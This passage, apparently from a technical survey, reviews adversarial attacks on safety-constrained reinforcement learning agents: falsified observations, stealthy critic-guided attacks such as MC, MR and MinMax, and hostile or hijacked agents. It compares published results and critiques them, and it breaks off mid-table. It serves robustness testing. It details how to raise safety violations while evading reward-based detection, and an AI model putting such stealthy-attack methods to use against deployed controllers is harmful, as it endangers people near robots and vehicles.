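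Liu and colleagues attacked policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian, the single-agent counterpart of MAPPO-Lagrangian. In the Run tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for covering distance, and its safety cost rises by 1 for each step outside two boundaries and by 1 for each step above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region, and each step outside that region adds 1 to the safety cost. The safety cost limit was 5 per episode. The attacker could change each number in the observation by 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged ant robot. The table gives mean reward / mean safety cost over 50 episodes and five training runs.

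| Task | Clean | Random noise | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
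| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

MC and MR pushed the cost over the limit in all six tasks. Temptation was clearest in Car-Run, where the car earned 11 per cent more reward and ran up a cost of 184 in a 200-step episode. MR was stealthy in four tasks. MC was strictly stealthy only in Car-Run, though an operator who tolerated a 2 per cent loss of reward would have missed it in three more tasks.

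The results for MAD are more mixed than its reputation suggests. It broke the limit in three tasks, and in Drone-Circle it raised safety cost more than any other attack. AMAD interfered far less often than MAD. It also broke the limit in three tasks, and it caused less safety cost than MAD in half of the tasks. Random noise broke the limit in four tasks. A tester who ran only MAD on the car would have passed two policies that random noise makes unsafe.

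Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in SAC-Lagrangian as in PPO-Lagrangian. SAC-Lagrangian, like its multi-agent relative HASAC-Lag, rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions, but more randomness gave no protection. In Car-Run, the MC attack raised the cost from below 1 to 42 at the weakest randomness setting and to 168 at the strongest.

### Which conclusions need a near-optimal policy

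The boundary result describes the optimal policy, and none of the six trained policies had a cost equal to the limit. For example, AMAD raised the car's cost in Car-Run from 0.2 to 3.7, which was still within the limit.

The guarantee for MR weakens in the same way. Suppose the best permitted policy at the crossing earns about 26.5 and B's trained policy, which waits too long, earns 25. An MR attack might make B wait less and raise the reward to 26 without causing a near miss. The guarantee applies to a trained policy only once the reward under attack exceeds that of the best permitted policy, which a tester rarely knows. Temptation also doesn't explain all of MR's success. MR broke the limit in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle even though reward fell by a third in the first and by more than four fifths in the second. The reward critic had presumably overestimated the value of some actions that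 turned out to be unrewarding and unsafe.

An exact MC attack needs no assumption about how good the policy is. The attacker can always leave an observation unchanged, so the highest achievable cost is never below the clean cost, and the attack is effective whenever some allowed falsification raises expected cost. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, an attacker gains nothing by choosing false observations at random. They also prove upper bounds on the attacked cost, which bear on how strong an attack to use. In practice, however, testers have to use a learned critic, and the guarantee no longer holds where the critic is wrong. That may be why MAD, which uses no critic, beat both MC and MR in Drone-Circle. When Liu and colleagues blended the MC and MR objectives, no weighting was clearly best, and they suspect that the best weighting depends on which critic is more accurate.

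The case for running MC and MR on an ordinary trained policy is mostly empirical. They pushed the safety cost over the limit in every task in the table, even though the policies did not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Attack models trained on reversed safety rules

An attacker without a cost critic can instead train a model to break the safety rule. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) starts from rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. B's task might be "eventually get 8 metres past the centre, and always stay more than 2 metres from other vehicles". Each part has a robustness value, the margin by which it holds. For an "always" rule, this is the smallest margin in the episode. B's closest approach in the clean episode was 1.8 metres, so the safety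 rule has a robustness of −0.2, which means it was violated.

The attacker reverses the rule to "eventually come within 2 metres of another vehicle" and trains a policy to achieve that, as if it controlled the victim's vehicle. During the attack, this policy proposes a harmful action at each step, and a gradient search looks for the allowed false observation that brings the victim's action closest to it. The attacker needs the rule, a simulator to train in, and either the victim's policy or an imitation of it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) shows that recorded safe behaviour can replace most of these requirements.

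The logic also shows why attacks that lower reward can fail to make agents any less safe. Jiang and colleagues trained some of their victims on the robustness of the whole task, which is the smaller of the goal's value and the safety rule's value. Suppose that B is 10 metres short of its goal and 3.6 metres from A. The goal's value is −10 and the safety rule's value is 1.6, so the robustness is −10. A collision would lower the safety rule's value to −2, but the robustness would stay at −10. An attacker who wants to lower the robustness therefore has no reason to cause a collision and will keep B from its goal instead.

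Against these victims, with observation changes of up to 0.10, an attack using the reversed-rule model and the victim's policy caused violations in 34.2 per cent of episodes in a task of reaching a goal among hazards, and in 24.8 per cent in a circle task. Without an attack, the rates were below 2 per cent. MAD, which had to use an imitation of the policy, reached 7.2 and 9.2 per cent. When the reversed-rule attack also had to use an imitation, it reached 20.8 and 16.8 per cent.

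Jiang and colleagues also compared MC with the reversed-rule attack on four algorithms that use a separate safety cost, across two tasks and four perturbation budgets. When neither attack had access to the victim's networks, MC caused more violations in 31 of the 32 combinations. In the circle task with PPO-Lagrangian and a budget of 0.10, the violation rate was 47.5 per cent under MC and 19.4 per cent under the reversed-rule attack. A tester who has a usable cost critic should therefore not expect the reversed-rule attack to replace MC.

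Their definition of stealth is also weaker than reward stealthiness, because it requires only that progress towards the goal, *as calculated from the false observations*, does not fall. In the hazard task, their strongest attack, which also had a model of the environment, met this condition with a budget of 0.15. Yet the share of episodes that reached the goal fell from more than 95 per cent to 19.6 per cent, a drop that anyone counting arrivals would have noticed.

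Attacks that lower reward do work when doing the task and staying safe are the same thing. In Cart-Pole, a controller keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and it fails if the pole falls or the cart drifts away. With changes to observations of up to 0.03, an attack model trained to lower reward made the controller fail in every episode, while under the reversed-rule attack the controller still succeeded in 54 per cent of episodes. Before choosing attacks, a tester should work out whether the agent could fail its task safely.

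### Attacks coupled over time

The perturbation budget limits each false reading separately, so an attacker could place A 40 centimetres too far forward at one step and 40 centimetres too far back at the next. Real disturbances such as wind seldom change that abruptly. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added a second limit, $\bar\epsilon$, on how much the perturbation may change between steps, usually set to a fifth of ε. In the worked example, the position error could then grow by 8 centimetres per step, so the attacker would need five steps to reach 40.

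The best attack under two limits cannot be stronger than the best attack under only one of them. A search under both limits may still find a stronger attack than a search under one, because it has fewer options to try and because a steady push in one direction can be harder to correct than one that alternates. Liang and colleagues measured only reward, not safety cost.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, brought the idea to safety cost, with an allowance that grows:

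$$\bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the previous perturbation and α is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets the rate of growth. If the allowance starts at 8 centimetres and α is 0.5, the error can reach 40 centimetres at the third step. By the sixth, the allowance exceeds 80 centimetres, the largest possible jump between two permitted errors, and the coupling no longer restricts anything. In episodes of 200 or 300 steps, much of the attack may therefore be an ordinary one.

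Their attack, Worst-TC, looks for actions that minimise $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$, with λ here a fixed weight below 1, so it tries to lower reward and raise cost together. Against PPO-Lagrangian policies without any defence, the mean reward / mean safety cost were:

| Task | Clean | Random noise | MC | Worst-TC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808 / 7.8 | 813 / 7.2 | 904 / 76.4 | 631 / 75.4 |
| Ball-Run | 1132 / 4.6 | 1090 / 5.2 | 1209 / 10.6 | 1058 / 241.5 |
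| Car-Circle | 175 / 0.2 | 175 / 0.2 | 197 / 25.6 | 151 / 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 814 / 0.0 | 808 / 54.5 | 882 / 282.0 | 684 / 30.8 |

Worst-TC was far more damaging than MC in Ball-Run, about equal in Ball-Circle and much weaker in both car tasks. In Car-Run it did less harm than random noise. It also lowered reward in every task, while MC raised it, so only MC was stealthy. Worst-TC also has a different objective from MC, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the coupling. Running MC with and without the second limit would do so. Until then, Worst-TC is worth adding to a test for cases like Ball-Run, where it produced a cost of 241.5 and MC produced only 10.6.

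## Coordinating altered observations across the team

When an attacker falsifies the observations of two vehicles, the harm from one false observation may depend on the other. Zhu and colleagues extend the MC attack to this case. They give every compromised agent a false observation, pass the resulting joint action to the cost critic, and adjust all the false observations together along the gradient. Unlike MC, their own method, the MinMax attack, first chooses harmful actions for the compromised agents, assuming that the benign agents will try to limit the damage. It then looks for observations that would produce those actions.

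### Deviations that do more harm together

Suppose B is due to cross C's lane just ahead of C, and the two would pass 2.6 metres apart. One false observation makes B brake slightly harder, and another makes C brake slightly less. Either change alone narrows the gap to about 2.2 metres. The policies are partly random, so this leaves a small chance of a near miss, and the cost critic predicts an extra cost of 0.1. Both changes together bring the vehicles within 2 metres for one step and add 1.0 to the cost.

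Zhu and colleagues call the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects *non-separable safety coupling*. Writing $\mathbf a_M^0$ for the compromised agents' normal actions and $\mathbf a_M$ for their altered ones, they define it as

$$\Delta_{\text{NSSC}}=\Delta_{\text{joint}}-\sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_{\text{joint}}=Q_C(s,\mathbf a_M,\mathbf a_U)-Q_C(s,\mathbf a_M^0,\mathbf a_U),$$

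where $\Delta_i$ is the increase in predicted cost when agent $i$ alone deviates. For B and C, the coupling is 1.0 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8. A tester who tried the two changes separately would see two negligible effects.

Coupling can also be negative. Suppose larger deviations are possible, and the two vehicles arrive together if only B holds back or only C hurries. Either change alone adds a cost of 1. If both happen, C passes first, B follows at a safe distance, and no cost is added. The coupling is then 0 − (1 + 1) = −2.

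To justify choosing the actions jointly, Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$J^\star_{\text{joint}}\;\ge\;J^\star_{\text{ind}}+\Delta_{\text{NSSC}}(\mathbf a_M^{\text{ind}}).$$

The left side is the largest increase that any joint choice can cause. On the right, $\mathbf a_M^{\text{ind}}$ is the set of actions found by optimising each agent separately, and $J^\star_{\text{ind}}$ is the sum of those actions' separate effects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that joint optimisation is no worse than independent optimisation when the coupling is zero or more, and strictly better when it is positive.

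That conclusion compares the joint attack with a sum of predictions, not with another attack. Adding the coupling to $J^\star_{\text{ind}}$ gives the exact effect of the separately chosen actions when the agents take them together. The best joint choice is always at least as harmful, whatever the sign of the coupling, because the separately chosen actions are one of the joint choices.

Positive coupling doesn't by itself show that coordination makes an attack stronger. In the example with a coupling of 0.8, a separate search and a joint search could easily pick the same two deviations and cause the same harm. A joint search makes a difference in the example with a coupling of −2, where the separate search sends both vehicles off course to no effect and the joint search alters only one. It also helps when two deviations look useless separately, so that a separate search would pick neither.

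### Whether benign agents resist

When B rushes towards A's path, A can brake and leave more room. Zhu and colleagues call such a response *Cooperative Resistance*: a change $\nu_U$ in the benign agents' actions that lowers the predicted safety cost. Their lemma states that for any small harmful change $\Delta\mathbf a_M$ by the compromised agents, there is a response that cancels it, up to a remainder that becomes negligible as the change shrinks:

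$$\nabla_{\mathbf a_U}Q_C^{\top}\,\nu_U=-\nabla_{\mathbf a_M}Q_C^{\top}\,\Delta\mathbf a_M+o(\|\Delta\mathbf a_M\|).$$

For example, suppose B brakes 0.5 metres per second squared less than it should, and this raises the predicted cost by 0.4. If each extra metre per second squared of braking by A lowers the predicted cost by 0.5, A can cancel the increase by braking 0.8 metres per second squared harder.

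In this form the lemma is almost automatic, because as long as A's braking affects the cost at all, some amount of it will offset B's error. The lemma doesn't show that A will brake, so Zhu and colleagues argue for that separately in their appendix. They assume that the benign agents know what the compromised agents are doing and choose their own actions again, maximising predicted reward while keeping predicted cost at or below a local limit. If the predicted cost was at that limit before the attack and stays there afterwards, any increase caused by B must be matched by a decrease from A.

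Deployed agents follow fixed policies, as Zhu and colleagues assume in the proofs of their cost bounds. An attack on B's observation leaves A's observation at that step unchanged, and the two agents act simultaneously, so A does not respond to the attack at that step.

Half a second later, A observes that B is further ahead than usual. A may then brake if B sometimes arrived early during training and braking led to higher reward. If such positions were rare in training, A may carry on or even speed up.

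The assumption about the limit is also doubtful. The training problem sets no per-state limit, and a team well below its episode limit can incur some extra cost without any agent adjusting. In the robot-hand task, the MAPPO-Lagrangian team had a clean cost of 0.0, so it was hardly at its limit.

Cooperative Resistance is best understood as a prediction, built into the attack, of what the benign agents will do next. Even a wrong prediction can be useful if it leads the attacker to avoid harm that the team could easily undo.

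### Choosing actions first and observations second

In its first stage, MinMax looks for target actions for the compromised agents that remain harmful after the benign agents' most helpful response:

$$\mathbf a_M^\star=\arg\max_{\mathbf a_M}\;\min_{\nu_U}\;Q\big(s,\mathbf a_M,\{a^j+\nu^j\}_{j\in U}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\nu^j\|_2\le\alpha\sigma^j .$$

Here $a^j$ is benign agent $j$'s normal action, $\sigma^j$ is the standard deviation of its actions, and α sets how strongly it may respond. The search starts from every agent's normal action. In each of five rounds, ten small steps move the benign actions to lower the critic's prediction, then one step moves the target actions to raise it.

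In the second stage, the attack looks for false observations that make each compromised policy output its target. Ten gradient steps reduce

$$\sum_{i\in M}\big\|\pi^i(s^i+\delta^i)-a^{i,\star}\big\|_2^2,$$

and after each step the algorithm brings any change larger than ε back within the budget.

Allowing for resistance can alter the attacker's choice. Suppose that B is compromised, A is benign, and the cost critic gives these predictions:

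| What B does | Cost if A carries on | Cost if A resists |
|---|---|---|
| Passes close in front of A | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Stops in A's lane | 1.6 | 1.4 |

MC would have B pass in front, while MinMax would have it stop. MinMax gains 0.6 if A resists but gives up 0.4 if A's policy continues regardless.

The resistance in the actual attack is much weaker than in this example. In a driving test, Zhu and colleagues found that the attack worked best with α between 0.04 and 0.06. If A's acceleration normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, an α of 0.05 lets the simulated A change it by only 0.025. A change that small would seldom reverse a choice like the one in the table.

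MinMax has two variants. MinMax-C uses the cost critic as $Q$, and MinMax-R uses the reward critic, which is meant to keep the attack stealthy. Neither sets an explicit minimum reward. The formula also fits MinMax-R awkwardly, because its inner step then searches for benign actions that lower *reward*, whereas Cooperative Resistance means lowering cost. The two goals coincide when the safer action also earns less reward, as when A brakes and loses time.

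The drawback of splitting the attack into two stages is that the first stage ignores the perturbation budget. In the earlier example of one false reading, the attacker could move B's acceleration only between −2.8 and −1.2. If the first stage sets a target of +1, the second can get no closer than −1.2. When the harm depends on coupling, missing one target can remove most of it. In the first example, if B's false reading works and C's does not, the extra cost is 0.1 instead of 1.0. MC avoids this problem because it searches over observations directly, so it considers only actions that the policies would take. MinMax partly avoids it by taking only five steps away from the normal actions.

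Both attacks also need a critic that takes actions as input. Gu and colleagues describe the critics in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as estimating only the value of states. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they obtained an action critic for teams trained with these algorithms. A tester would have to fit one from recorded episodes, and a poor fit would weaken the attack.

### Results on the robot hands

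In the main experiment, six agents control two robot hands that must turn two objects around each other. The safety cost rises by 1 for every step in which one finger of the first hand moves beyond its permitted range. The attacker could change each number in a compromised agent's observation by up to 0.06. With three compromised agents, the mean reward / mean safety cost were:

| Attack | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | WCMASAC | HASAC-Lag |
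|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 526.3 / 66.1 | 618.7 / 0.0 | 632.9 / 7.2 | 542.7 / 26.9 |
| Random noise | 497.4 / 128.8 | 597.4 / 0.0 | 609.7 / 8.1 | 501.9 / 46.9 |
| MAD | 507.3 / 97.6 | 614.7 / 0.0 | 626.0 / 16.2 | 531.6 / 39.7 |
| MC | 528.0 / 122.6 | 623.5 / 18.6 | 630.0 / 20.8 | 546.8 / 42.2 |
| MR | 550.7 / 117.9 | 641.0 / 9.4 | 652.2 / 15.8 | 574.3 / 46.7 |
| MinMax-R | 567.2 / 122.5 | 653.1 / 12.9 | 660.5 / 23.6 | 586.4 / 50.1 |
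| MinMax-C | 537.6 / 129.8 | 626.6 / 21.4 | 634.9 / 26.3 | 552.4 / 46.8 |

The MAPPO-Lagrangian team is the clearest example of why testers need attacks guided by a critic. Random noise and MAD left its cost at zero with one, two or three compromised agents, so a test using only those attacks would have found no problem. MinMax-C raised the cost to 21.4 and the reward from 618.7 to 626.6. MC raised the cost almost as much, to 18.6.

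The MACPO team shows nearly the opposite result. Random noise raised its cost by 62.7 and MinMax-C raised it by 63.7, so inaccurate sensors alone make this team much less safe. The noise also cut its reward by 5.5 per cent, which an operator watching reward might have noticed. Under MinMax-C, the reward stayed above its clean level. On HASAC-Lag, random noise matched MinMax-C in cost but again reduced reward.

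Zhu and colleagues ran the same comparison with one and two compromised agents. A MinMax variant produced the highest cost in all 12 combinations of algorithm and number of compromised agents, MinMax-C in nine and MinMax-R in three. Its cost exceeded that of the better of MC and MR by between 5 per cent (HASAC-Lag with two compromised agents) and 54 per cent (MAPPO-Lagrangian with one, where the costs were only 8.3 and 5.4).

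Both MinMax variants and MR kept the mean reward at or above its clean level in all 12 combinations. MC reduced it below that level in four, always by less than 1 per cent. An operator who tolerated a loss of 5 points would have missed MC every time, so MinMax-C is stealthier than MC only if no loss is acceptable.

### Wide spreads and missing limits

The cost is 21.4 ± 9.6 under MinMax-C and 18.6 ± 9.3 under MC. Zhu and colleagues don't say what the ± values measure in their main results. In their table of running times, ± is the standard deviation over ten runs. In the main results, it could instead be a standard deviation over episodes, which would mean something different.

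Zhu and colleagues' appendix offers better evidence because it compares the attacks in pairs. For MAPPO-Lagrangian with three compromised agents, MinMax-C caused 2.8 more cost than MC, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 5.57. They made 24 such comparisons, each between MinMax-C and MC or between MinMax-R and MR. All favoured MinMax, with one-sided p-values below 0.05.

The individual comparisons are less certain than that suggests. Seven of the 24 intervals include zero. Zhu and colleagues don't state how many paired runs they used per comparison, but the intervals and p-values are consistent only with five. They also did not correct for running so many tests. The interval widths vary oddly too. For MinMax-R against MR on WCMASAC, the interval is about 17 points wide with two compromised agents and less than 1 point wide with three. Because the differences consistently favor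 MinMax, it is probably somewhat stronger than MC and MR on this task, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Some of the verdicts on stealth have even weaker support. With one compromised MAPPO-Lagrangian agent, MinMax-C counts as stealthy because the mean reward was 619.3 under attack and 618.7 without it, a difference of 0.6 with a spread of ±41.3. The statistical test of reward in the appendix doesn't resolve this, because it checks whether MinMax earned at most 5 per cent less than MC or MR and doesn't compare it with the clean team.

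The main results give MinMax-R a cost of 21.5 for WCMASAC with two compromised agents, but a later table, which varies the number of search steps, gives 15.1 for what should be the same default settings. The paired comparison agrees with 21.5. If 15.1 is right, MinMax-R's cost is only slightly above MR's 14.3 and is below MC's 16.1. The later table also gives MinMax-C a reward of 631.1 in this case, just below the clean 632.9, so by the strict rule the attack would no longer be stealthy. The two tables give the same default results for MACPO.

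The missing cost limits are a more serious gap for judging safety. Zhu and colleagues say only that they followed the reference settings for these benchmarks. Gu and colleagues list a limit of 5 for the six-agent running robot described below, but none for the hands. Their limits for other tasks range from 0.2 to 30.

On the hand task, the choice of limit would change the result for every team except MACPO's. With a limit of 5, the MACPO, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag teams were already unsafe before the attack, and only the MAPPO-Lagrangian team went from safe to unsafe. With a limit of 30, the MAPPO-Lagrangian and WCMASAC teams stayed safe under every attack in the table, the HASAC-Lag team went from safe to unsafe, and the MACPO team was unsafe throughout.

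Zhu and colleagues argue from their results that safety rules make agents more predictable and more dependent on one another, which gives attackers something to exploit. Their experiments can't confirm this, because all four victims were trained with safety limits. A team trained on reward alone might have been just as easy to attack, or easier.

### Locomotion and driving

The hand task tests coordination less well than the locomotion task because its safety cost depends on one finger. In the locomotion task, six agents control the joints of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a corridor. According to the benchmark's project page, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, bombs move along the corridor with the robot, which incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is within 9 metres of one. The robot's position depends on all six joints, so several small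 errors could plausibly add up.

With a perturbation budget of 0.08, MinMax-R caused the highest cost for all four algorithms, and MR was also effective, although neither attack uses the cost critic. They probably raise cost because running faster earns more reward and also brings the robot close to the bombs more often, which would make this a tempting problem as defined earlier. Random noise and MAD often cut the reward sharply once several agents were compromised. In a further test on MACPO with varying budgets, MC was again among the strongest attacks. Zhu and colleagues show the locomotion results only as graphs, so the margins are hard to judge.

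The better variant depends on the task, so a tester should run both. On the hands, MinMax-R left the MAPPO-Lagrangian team's cost close to zero for most perturbation budgets, while MinMax-C raised it. On the running robot, MinMax-C was the weaker of the two.

In the driving task, six vehicles meet at a crossing without traffic lights. The safety cost depends on the time to collision (TTC), which is how long two vehicles would take to collide at their present velocities. At each step it is

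$$c_t=k\sum_{i<j}\mathbb 1[d_{ij}\le d_{\text{safe}}]\,\max(0,\ \tau_{\text{safe}}-\mathrm{TTC}_{ij}),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between vehicles $i$ and $j$, and $k$ is a scaling constant. If the threshold $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ were 3 seconds, two nearby vehicles that were 1.2 seconds from colliding would add $1.8k$. Each term depends on the motion of two vehicles, so this cost would suit a test of coordinated attacks. Zhu and colleagues used the task only to examine parts of their method, however, with a WCMASAC team, a perturbation budget of 0.04 and a single compromised vehicle.

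### How much the coordination contributes

In the driving test, Zhu and colleagues ran both variants with and without the stage that selects target actions. Without that stage and with α set to zero, MinMax-C becomes MC and MinMax-R becomes MR. Including the stage raised the average cost, most clearly for MinMax-C. Only one vehicle was compromised, so it had no partner to coordinate with and its coupling was zero by definition. The increase must therefore come from something else, such as the different search procedure.

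The hand task points the same way. These are the costs under MC / MinMax-C:

| Compromised agents | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | WCMASAC | HASAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9 / 106.5 | 5.4 / 8.3 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 33.8 / 35.3 |
| 2 | 119.3 / 126.4 | 9.4 / 10.7 | 16.1 / 18.8 | 41.1 / 43.1 |
| 3 | 122.6 / 129.8 | 18.6 / 21.4 | 20.8 / 26.3 | 42.2 / 46.8 |

If coordination explained MinMax-C's lead, the lead should be near zero with one compromised agent and grow as the attacker adds more. It grows from 3.3 to 5.5 for WCMASAC and from 1.5 to 4.6 for HASAC-Lag, but it shrinks from 9.6 to 7.2 for MACPO and hardly changes for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Even where the lead grows, coordination may not be the reason, because MC also adjusts all the false observations together and can exploit coupling. A cleaner test would be to compromise two or more agents and run MinMax twice, once choosing the target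 actions jointly and once choosing each agent's target as if the others were behaving normally.

The evidence for Cooperative Resistance is also indirect. Zhu and colleagues compared the predicted direction of change in the benign vehicles' actions with the actual direction at the next step. The two directions matched more closely when the attack modelled resistance, especially in episodes with high cost. But vehicles near a crossing constantly change their acceleration even without an attack, so some of the agreement may reflect ordinary driving. To isolate the attack's effect, a tester could save the simulator's state, run the next few steps with and without the false observation, using the same random numbers, and compare what the benign vehicles do.

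Extra searching seems to make little difference. Against MACPO with two compromised agents, MinMax-C reached a cost of 119.4 with one round of target selection, 126.4 with the default five and 125.7 with ten. The number of steps in the other searches increased along with the rounds. With the least searching, MinMax-C did no better than MC, which reached 119.3.

With two compromised agents, MinMax took about 0.6 seconds per step and MC about 0.4, so a fair comparison would let MC search for longer. With four, MinMax still took about 0.6 seconds, while MC took about 0.7. A simulation can be paused until the attack is computed, and at 0.6 seconds per step, an episode of 1,000 steps takes about ten minutes. At the crossing, a step lasts half a second, so a false reading that took 0.6 seconds to compute would arrive after B had already acted.

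## Training hostile agents that act in the shared environment

An attacker who controls one vehicle can endanger the others just by driving it in a way they handle badly. Computing time is less of an obstacle than in an observation attack, because the attacker trains the hostile vehicle's policy in advance and then runs it like any other policy.

### Why fixed victims make the training easier

Learning alongside other learners is hard because everyone's behaviour keeps changing. An attacker usually avoids this problem because its victims' policies are frozen. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The hostile agent can then treat its victims as part of the environment.

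Let $h$ be the hostile agent and $U$ the benign agents, with fixed policies $\pi_U$. In state $s$ the hostile agent chooses $a^h$, the benign agents draw their actions $\mathbf a_U$ from their policies, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a^h,\mathbf a_U)$. Averaging over the benign agents' actions gives

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a^h)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_U\sim\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,a^h,\mathbf a_U)\big].$$

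The attacker's action is the only one left in this rule, so the attacker has an ordinary single-agent problem and can use any standard learning algorithm. The algorithm needs many practice episodes with the victims, or with a good copy of them, but it doesn't need their weights or gradients. If the victims remember earlier observations, the state has to include their memory for the reduction to a single-agent problem to be exact.

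An exact solution would give the most harm this hostile agent can do to this team. Training rarely finds that solution, so the harm a tester measures is a lower bound on the worst case, as it is for white-box attacks.

### Rewarding harm to others

Most attackers of this kind learn to lower the victims' reward. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that against a constrained learner, an adversary can concentrate on breaking the constraint instead. For a safe team, the hostile agent's problem becomes

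$$\max_{\pi^h}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{i\in U}C^i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,C^h(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\le c^h.$$

The inner sum excludes the hostile agent because the team total that Zhu and colleagues use would reward a hijacked vehicle for its own speeding. The optional condition on the right gives the hostile agent its own cost limit. With $c^h=0$, it has to do its damage while obeying the rules. With this condition, the problem has the same form as the team's own training problem, so algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian can solve it.

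Even with $C^h$ left out, the tester still has to decide how to count near misses between the hostile vehicle, C, and a benign one. If each vehicle has its own cost, C can raise B's cost by driving at it, so ramming may be the easiest behavior to learn. The tester can give these near misses a weight $w$ and those between benign vehicles a weight of 1. With $w=1$, the test mostly measures how well the team avoids a dangerous driver. With $w=0$, C gains only by making A and B endanger each other, which better tests their coordination.

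The closest published match to this objective is in Liu's (2023) thesis, *The Security and Robustness of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL) Algorithms*, which adds safety costs to a family of simple two-dimensional tasks. Depending on the task, an agent incurs a cost of 5 for each collision with another agent, each collision with an obstacle, or each step in a zone where communication fails. Liu first trains the whole team on reward, then freezes all but one member and trains that one to accumulate as much safety cost as possible. The objective doesn't exclude the hostile member's own violations, so in the last kind of task it could accumulate cost just by staying in the zone. Liu intends the resulting policy to provide examples of unsafe behaviour for a defence to learn from. The thesis's attack experiments measure lost reward, so they don't show how much safety cost such an agent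 can produce.

### The origin of adversarial policies

Gleave and colleagues introduced the method in two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The others were a penalty shoot-out and two kinds of sumo wrestling. The victims were strong published policies that had trained against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as long. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

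In You Shall Not Pass, the hostile blocker won 86 per cent of games, while a normal blocker won 47 per cent. The hostile blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win.

To find out how the hostile blocker won, Gleave and colleagues *masked* the runner, replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a constant. The masked runner beat the hostile blocker 99 per cent of the time. The blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. Against a normal blocker, the masked runner lost 78 per cent of games, more than it had lost without the mask.

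The method worked less well in other games. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game, the attacker learnt to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents won. The method also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, whose joints give the victim fewer numbers to observe. Gleave and colleagues think this supports their hypothesis that an attacker does better when it controls more of what the victim observes.

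Retraining the runner against the hostile blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. A runner retrained only against this blocker lost its ability to beat a normal one. Mixing in normal opponents reduced this loss, but the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. They won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, so retraining had apparently stopped attackers from confusing the runner but not from tripping it.

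These experiments measured wins, and neither player had a safety cost, but a tester can still use the masking test to study safety. Suppose D, the outsider at the crossing, creeps over its line, and B reacts by stopping in A's path. The tester reruns the episode with B's observation of D fixed at a point behind the line. If the near misses between A and B disappear, B's reaction caused them. Near misses between B and D need separate treatment, since a vehicle that can't see D may well drive into it.

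### Turning a team member against its team

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, moved the attacker inside a cooperative team. They took over one member and compared four strategies. Two amount to self-destruction, in that the hijacked agent does its own job badly:

- The *randomly timed* attack replaces its action with one from a random policy at a set share of steps.
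- The *strategically timed* attack does so only when the agent strongly prefers one action, which suggests that the choice matters.

The other two go after the teammates, using policies trained by reinforcement learning:

- The *counterfactual* attack looks for actions that would change the teammates' predicted behaviour as much as possible.
- The *zero-sum* attack minimises the team's reward.

The attacks targeted teams trained on reward with two standard algorithms, MADDPG and QMIX. In the navigation task, three agents try to cover three landmarks. The other task is a three-against-three battle in the computer game StarCraft II. In the black-box attacks, the attacker watched the team, inferred a reward function that would explain its behaviour, and trained imitations of its policies. The strongest attacks cut team reward by 33 to 89.6 per cent, depending on the task. The white-box results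 below are for attacks at a quarter of all steps and at every step.

| Strategy | Landmarks covered, 25% / 100% of steps | Battles won, 25% / 100% of steps |
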